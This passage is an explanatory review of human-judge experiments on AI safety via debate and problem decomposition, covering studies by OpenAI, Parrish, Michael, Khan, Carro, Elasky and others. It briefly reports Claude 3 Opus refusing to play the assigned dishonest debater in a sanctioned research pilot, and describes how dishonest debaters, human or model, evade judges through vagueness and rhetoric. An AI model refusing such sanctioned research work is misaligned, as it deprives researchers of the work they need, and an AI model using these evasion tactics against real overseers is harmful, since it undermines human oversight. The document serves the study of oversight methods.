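Many of the 43 trials tested psychotherapy. The part of a patient's result that depends on the individual therapist is called a therapist effect. Judd and colleagues use therapy to illustrate the general problem. A researcher who compares two depression treatments but ignores who provided them may mistake good therapists for a good treatment.

Researchers estimate such an effect by checking how much more therapists' average results vary than they would by luck alone. The same method works for judges. If twenty judges were all 80% accurate and answered 50 questions each, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If the observed standard deviation is 9, the standard deviation of the judges' true accuracy is √(9² − 5.7²) ≈ 7 points. Reporting only the observed figure would exaggerate the worker effect.

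The calculation assumes that everyone had equally hard cases. A therapist who takes the most severely ill patients may look worse than a less skilled colleague, and so may a judge who gets the most confusing nodes. Judges are easier to compare fairly because twenty of them can answer the same question, but a patient can't start the same treatment afresh with twenty therapists.

### Choosing people or changing the process

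*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) compared two ways of improving results. One is to select and train the workers, and the other is to change the procedure, for instance by having later workers check earlier answers. The study tested 34 combinations of task and method, with 40 workers and 50 items in each, and collected about 68,000 labels. Its evidence about decomposition is indirect, because the workers labelled short items and nobody split a question.

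The three tasks in the first experiment were estimating how many people were in a picture, rating how positive or negative a tweet was, and finding the word that didn't belong in a list. Some workers had to get four out of five reading comprehension questions right before they could start. Some studied examples and then had to label eight out of ten practice items correctly. Others did both or neither. Half the groups could earn a bonus equal to their pay for matching the answer most workers gave.

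Without selection or training, workers were right about 55% to 80% of the time, depending on the task. With selection, training or both, the range was about 65% to 95%. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Workers who were both selected and trained and could earn the bonus did best on every task. Adam, who led a university class discussion of the study, pointed out that workers selected only by their record on the platform (at least 95% approval and 100 completed tasks) did worse than unselected ones on all three tasks.

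The second experiment used a harder task, rating how credible a tweet was. One group could again earn a bonus for matching the majority. Another could earn one under Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme that also asks people to predict others' answers and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. A third competed to give the most convincing answer and reason, and a fourth chose the best of the third group's answers. The group with the majority bonus matched the crowd's most common answer most often, perhaps partly because it was paid to do so. But when Mitra and colleagues compared the ratings with those of three librarians, they found no significant difference between the groups.

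Mitra and colleagues conclude that improving the workers does more than improving the process. Their first experiment is good evidence that selection and training help. The second is weaker evidence that they help more than process changes do. It compared different incentives and checks across four groups, but all four had been selected and trained, so there was no unprepared group using the same checks.

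The statistical tests also treated every label as independent. If each group has 40 workers who label 50 items each, with an average accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation in ability of 10 points, the standard error for the difference between two groups is about 2.6 points. Treating the 2,000 labels in each group as independent reduces it to 1.4 points. The gains of 10 to 15 points from preparing workers would probably remain significant in a more careful analysis, but some of the smaller differences might not.

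To compare the effects of training and decomposition directly, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained workers, each with and without decomposition. Suppose untrained workers scored 60% without decomposition and 65% with it, while trained workers scored 75% and 85%. Training would add 15 points without decomposition and 20 with it. Decomposition would add 5 points for untrained workers and 10 for trained ones, so researchers who tested only one kind of worker would misjudge how much decomposition helps the other.

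## What happened when studies changed the people

Debate experiments, in which two experts argue before a less informed judge, offer the closest comparisons between groups of workers, because several research teams have run them in much the same way with very different people. The judges have included Mechanical Turk workers, freelancers, student debaters, people who had never written code, and Prolific members who each judged one debate. No team changed only the people, though; the rules, questions or debaters usually changed too, so readers have to infer what effect the change of people had.

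### OpenAI changes its judges, then its rules

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the human debates that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their answers before they saw anything and after they saw a single explanation that might be right or wrong.

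The team soon worried about the workers, who tried to finish as fast as possible even after being screened for ability. It switched to better judges and let them talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

Barnes and colleagues give no success rates for this stage. The new judges had more ability, motivation and time, and they could ask questions, but these advantages weren't enough, so hurried workers can't have been the only problem. Failure with excellent judges is also a more serious problem for a set of rules than failure with poor ones, since few organisations could hire better people.

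Dishonest debaters could avoid committing to a position. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same after the ice melted if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. After a few such exchanges, the judge could hardly keep track of which objections still needed an answer.

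OpenAI changed the rules to deal with these problems one at a time:

1. The debaters pick one disputed claim, and the next round is only about that claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim, much as in Ought's Most Interesting Branch.
2. Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, and a dishonest debater could pretend to have meant whatever was convenient. The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know what has happened since. If the copy's answer contradicts the opponent's later argument, the debater can show the judge both. Nobody can copy a person, so one practical version uses teams of two.
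3. The next problem was an argument too big for either debater to understand fully. The honest debater may know that it contains a mistake somewhere without being able to find it, and under the rules of the time the argument would then stand.

The team also stopped measuring small differences between groups. Its target was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. Barnes and colleagues don't report reaching that target.

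Most of this testing took place inside the team. Insiders are good at breaking rules because they know the weak points, and each failure gave OpenAI something specific to fix. But success with insiders would not have shown that the final rules worked for anyone else. For example, judges were supposed to treat an argument as stronger if the opponent had raised no further objections, and a newcomer might easily forget this or give it too much weight. The pool of experienced people was also small. One contractor OpenAI thanked, Erol Akbaba, is apparently the person who devised claim validation for Ought. OpenAI meant to bring in outsiders to attack the rules once they seemed reliable.

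### Short debates that didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) returned to Mechanical Turk for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, but chose their workers carefully. They used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Fourteen experienced freelance writers each argued for a right or a wrong answer and picked quotations to support it. The judges then had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the quotations and, unlike in Ought's game, the story itself.

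Workers needed an approval rating of at least 98% and 5,000 accepted tasks to be considered. Of the 400 who took a reading test, 249 passed the 90% mark and 194 went on to judge. The judges earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each right answer, so guessing paid poorly, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right.

About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had named as the most tempting alternative. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations as well. With both quotations and arguments, they were right 71.7% of the time, so adding the arguments didn't help.

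Workers who did at least 50 questions under one condition improved by about four percentage points, mostly after the first twenty. The improvement was similar whether or not they saw arguments, so practice did not make them better at using a debate. People who did well under one condition also tended to do well under the others, though the correlations were modest (0.15 to 0.43). In a survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or come to find them too misleading, and these 21 were no less accurate than the rest.

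One possible explanation was that the arguments didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments. They also changed the judges. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 most accurate and gave them five minutes per judgement.

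With arguments and counter-arguments, these judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Without either, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not significant, and 16 judges are too few to rule out a small benefit. But these results don't suggest that better readers with more time would have improved the first study's results.

Changing the judges' instructions and pay had a clearer effect than the debate did. Some judges told Parrish and colleagues that they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses to favour abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and explained that knowing when to abstain was part of the job. Among judges who saw both rounds of arguments, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, and wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%.

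### Experienced debaters and a different result

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same set. Judges were right in 84% of debates between human experts, compared with 74% of consultancies with a single adviser.

The 19 participants were very different from Parrish's. Twelve were students from New York University's debating team, all with at least a year of competitive debating, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The same people debated and judged, so a judge usually knew from experience what it was like to defend a wrong answer. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score. They met regularly to discuss cases that judges had got wrong, and shared advice such as asking an adviser to quote the lines around a suspicious quotation.

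It is tempting to give these people the credit. Michael and colleagues instead offer three explanations that are all about the rules:

- Their debates had no fixed length, so a liar always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose the lie.
- Judges could ask the debaters questions.
- Judges couldn't read the story. Parrish's judges could search it themselves, and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

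The third explanation is probably the strongest. Parrish's freelancers were right about 75% of the time without any arguments, so debate had to improve on a fairly good baseline. In New York, judges started 91% of debates with 45% to 55% confidence in either answer. The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish tested debate against no arguments, while Michael tested it against an adviser who might be lying. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because debate could easily beat the unreliable adviser and still add nothing for someone who can look up the answer.

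The evidence on whether it helps to let judges ask questions is mixed. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about computer science in which the judge, a layperson who was there throughout, believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The judge had said so little that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, reports that letting judges speak between rounds made little difference to human accuracy in a larger experiment that year. Perhaps questions help mainly when a judge misunderstands what is being debated.

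The New York debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, so the number of rounds alone is unlikely to explain much. The threat of another round may still have kept debaters more honest. Some judges gave up this protection by deciding after a single round, as happened in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong.

These results don't show that the people were unimportant. Judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and a less attentive group would presumably miss such arguments more often. The two best judges together judged 36 debates and got them all right. If each judged 18, someone who is normally right 84% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right, so one perfect record in a group of 19 could be luck.

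Different people took part in the debates and the consultancies, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained just significant (p = 0.0487) after an adjustment for who was judging. Differences in practice are harder to rule out. When the regular feedback sessions started, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle a consultant. Some of the wrong answers in consultancies (26%) may have been beginners' mistakes, which would make debate look better by comparison.

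### The same judges with different debaters

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with language models as the experts. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they hired 30 people through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral. They trained them and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with other judges' verdicts and explaining their decisions well. They deliberately didn't select workers for answering correctly, because an organisation that needs debate won't have the correct answers to check against.

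These judges couldn't read the stories either. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and software picked the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. That model is long out of date, so the experiment is now mainly interesting for its judges. Like the New York judges, they were right ten percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on using university debaters.

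| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one round | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 90 seconds | Reading test, immediate feedback | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish, two rounds | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | 5 minutes | Pilot, feedback on bonuses | No gain from arguments |
| Michael | 19 students and researchers | None | Long practice, group feedback | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
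| Khan | 21 of 30 Pareto workers | None | Training and a test phase | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

In both successful studies, the judges had no access to the story and were better prepared than most of Parrish's judges. Either difference could explain the success, and the table doesn't show which one mattered. A team could test this quite cheaply by giving half of a well-trained group the story and the other half only the quotations.

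A later project at New York University came closer to holding the judges constant. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five Pareto workers who could not program and had already taken part in Khan's experiments. They saw a short piece of code and two possible outputs, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant, and then decided which output was correct. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

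Judges were right in eight of the ten debates in each pilot. In consultancies, they were right in all ten in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. A gap this large (16 of 20 against 19 of 20) would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is no evidence that debate is worse. But the results do show that people who have practised judging debates won't necessarily benefit from a debate in a new setting.

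The author attributes the result to the debaters and doesn't count it against debate itself. GPT-4-Turbo was very bad at lying. When it had to argue that the sentence "Hello world" begins with the word "I", it appealed to a "metaphorical" reading of the program. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On harder questions, the honest debater made mistakes too. The judges also weren't always as dependent on the debaters as the design required, since one reported working through the code step by step.

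The judges also had a search engine, but they used it only once or twice per session and often badly, for instance by looking up the name of a variable. Their experience with debates about science fiction hadn't taught them how to check a claim about code. One reader suggested asking both AIs what to search for, which five minutes of instruction might have taught the judges to do.

### People who judge a single debate

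*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), one of two recent studies that looked at what people believed before the debate, included judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and judges who were sceptical. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups. Language models that imitated such people were more accurate than the human judges, at up to 78.5%, which is a reason not to treat them as stand-ins for human judges.

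Carro and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They made sure about half the judges held a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Nobody received training in judging, and the debaters had no secret text to quote.

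Judges in the debate group went from 38 right answers out of 92 (41.3%) to 53 out of 92 (57.6%). Judges who talked to a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but this group happened to start about ten points below the other, so part of the rise may be a return to the level of guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time.

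Combining judges seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Collecting several independent votes from untrained judges may therefore work better than having them discuss the debate.

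These scores are far below the 84% and 88% from the story debates, but training isn't the only possible reason. The topics were harder to settle, and the judges had no verified quotations to rely on. Rhetoric can also sway judges who have had a little practice. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 Prolific members each judge one debate about a detective story, after a practice round with immediate feedback. When one side used devices such as jargon, longer speeches or fallacies, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, although the evidence in the story was the same.

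### Is there a threshold?

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. They argue that a strong judge can follow an argument they couldn't have thought of, check it for consistency and compare it with known facts. A strong judge may start with a bias but will drop it when an honest debater points it out. A weak judge accepts misleading evidence that fits what they already believe, and won't listen when someone explains why it is misleading. A debater's best strategy is then to exploit the bias, so the judge may end up further from the truth than without a debate.

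If they are right, the gain from debate should increase with a judge's ability and be negative at the bottom. The New York study allows a rough check, because Michael and colleagues estimated how much judges differed in each setting. Converted into percentages, their estimates imply the following accuracy for an average judge and for judges one standard deviation below and above the average:

| | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
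|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between humans | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultant | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between AIs | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultant | 52% | 86% | 97% |

With human experts, the weaker judge was 19 points better in debates and the stronger judge only four. The conjecture predicts the opposite. Debate seems to have reduced the differences between judges, perhaps because the opponent did some of the work a weak judge would otherwise have neglected.

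The numbers are unreliable, since they come from rounded estimates for at most 19 people, and the weaker judges in debates weren't necessarily the weaker ones in consultancies. Everyone in this group may also have been above the threshold. Carro and colleagues found a similar tendency among ordinary Prolific members. Judges who started out less confident gained about four points more than confident ones, but this could easily be chance, and confidence isn't the same as ability.

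Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported a threshold in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), but their judges were language models, not people. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model examined the solution and said whether it agreed. Without debate, the judge saw only the first copy's defense of its answer.

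Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, improving the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, it made practically no difference (−0.2 and +1.4 points).

Elasky and colleagues found that successful judges almost always checked the critic's objections, while unsuccessful judges tended to repeat them without testing them. When one critic pointed out that a program accepted an impossible request, the judge worked through a small case and changed its verdict. In one of these pairs, judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own in 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 31% with one. When a critic correctly objected that a program failed for an input of zero, the judge wrote out a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain.

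This supports half of the conjecture. Debate neither helped nor harmed the weakest judges. It also made no difference when the judge was already as good as the critic at spotting mistakes, so there may be an upper limit on the judge's ability as well as a lower one. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues say their explanation fits their own results well but don't claim it is a general law.

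Carro's model judges provide some evidence that reading debates can make a judge less accurate. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% accuracy. But a judge's starting accuracy didn't reliably predict the effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, then GPT-5.2 rose to 90% while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The size of the gain also depends on what researchers compare debate with. The New York consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, while Elasky's defended whatever answer it had produced, so Elasky's gain of 14 to 16 points and New York's gain of ten are not comparable. Recchia and colleagues describe several such variants and mention criticism of using the New York kind as a benchmark.

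The difference between checking an objection and repeating it may be the most useful idea here for human judges. Researchers can see in a transcript which of the two a judge did, and they can teach judges to check, whereas general ability is hard to change. Nobody has yet run an experiment that measures how often human judges check objections and tests whether debate helps those who do and harms those who don't.

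### What do the failures show?

Critics of decomposition see the failed experiments as evidence against the whole idea. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that problem factorization, or splitting a problem into pieces for different people, works badly in practice. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and cited Ought's experiments as a sign that people can't solve hard problems this way. Defenders reply that the participants were inexperienced and the decomposition trees were far too small.

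Relay is weak evidence for Wentworth's view. Most of its players had little practice, so the reply about inexperience is a good one here. Also, nobody knows how many of the problems they would have solved alone.

The workers' limitations are a less convincing explanation for the failures in OpenAI's debates. Those judges were able, motivated and unhurried, and the debates still failed for reasons that more practice might not have fixed. A dishonest debater who gets better at being vague is harder to pin down, so practice on both sides could even have made the debates worse. Parrish's workers did get better with practice, but not at using arguments. OpenAI's troubles with ambiguity give some support to Wentworth's broader point that problems are hard to divide up, since a claim that is clear in its original context often becomes unclear when cut to 250 characters.

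However, these failures came from particular rules, and debates under other rules worked. In New York, judges were usually right after seeing quotations that made up only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues also say that arguments too big to check, the problem OpenAI was left with, weren't a significant obstacle in their debates. A few well-chosen quotations can evidently be enough to judge a question about a text. These debates are still easier than full decomposition, because one judge follows the entire debate and nobody has to work on an isolated piece.

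The reply that the trees were too small is harder to assess, because nobody has finished a large one. So far, adding another layer has helped little. Ought's claim trees were about as accurate with subclaims as without them, and Parrish's counter-arguments made no difference. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. These were all shallow structures, and a much deeper tree might behave differently. But larger trees also need more workers and give mistakes more chances to spread, so their advantage would have to outweigh both. Anyone who blames a failure on the size of the tree should be able to say how large a tree would have been enough, because otherwise no affordable experiment could ever count against decomposition.
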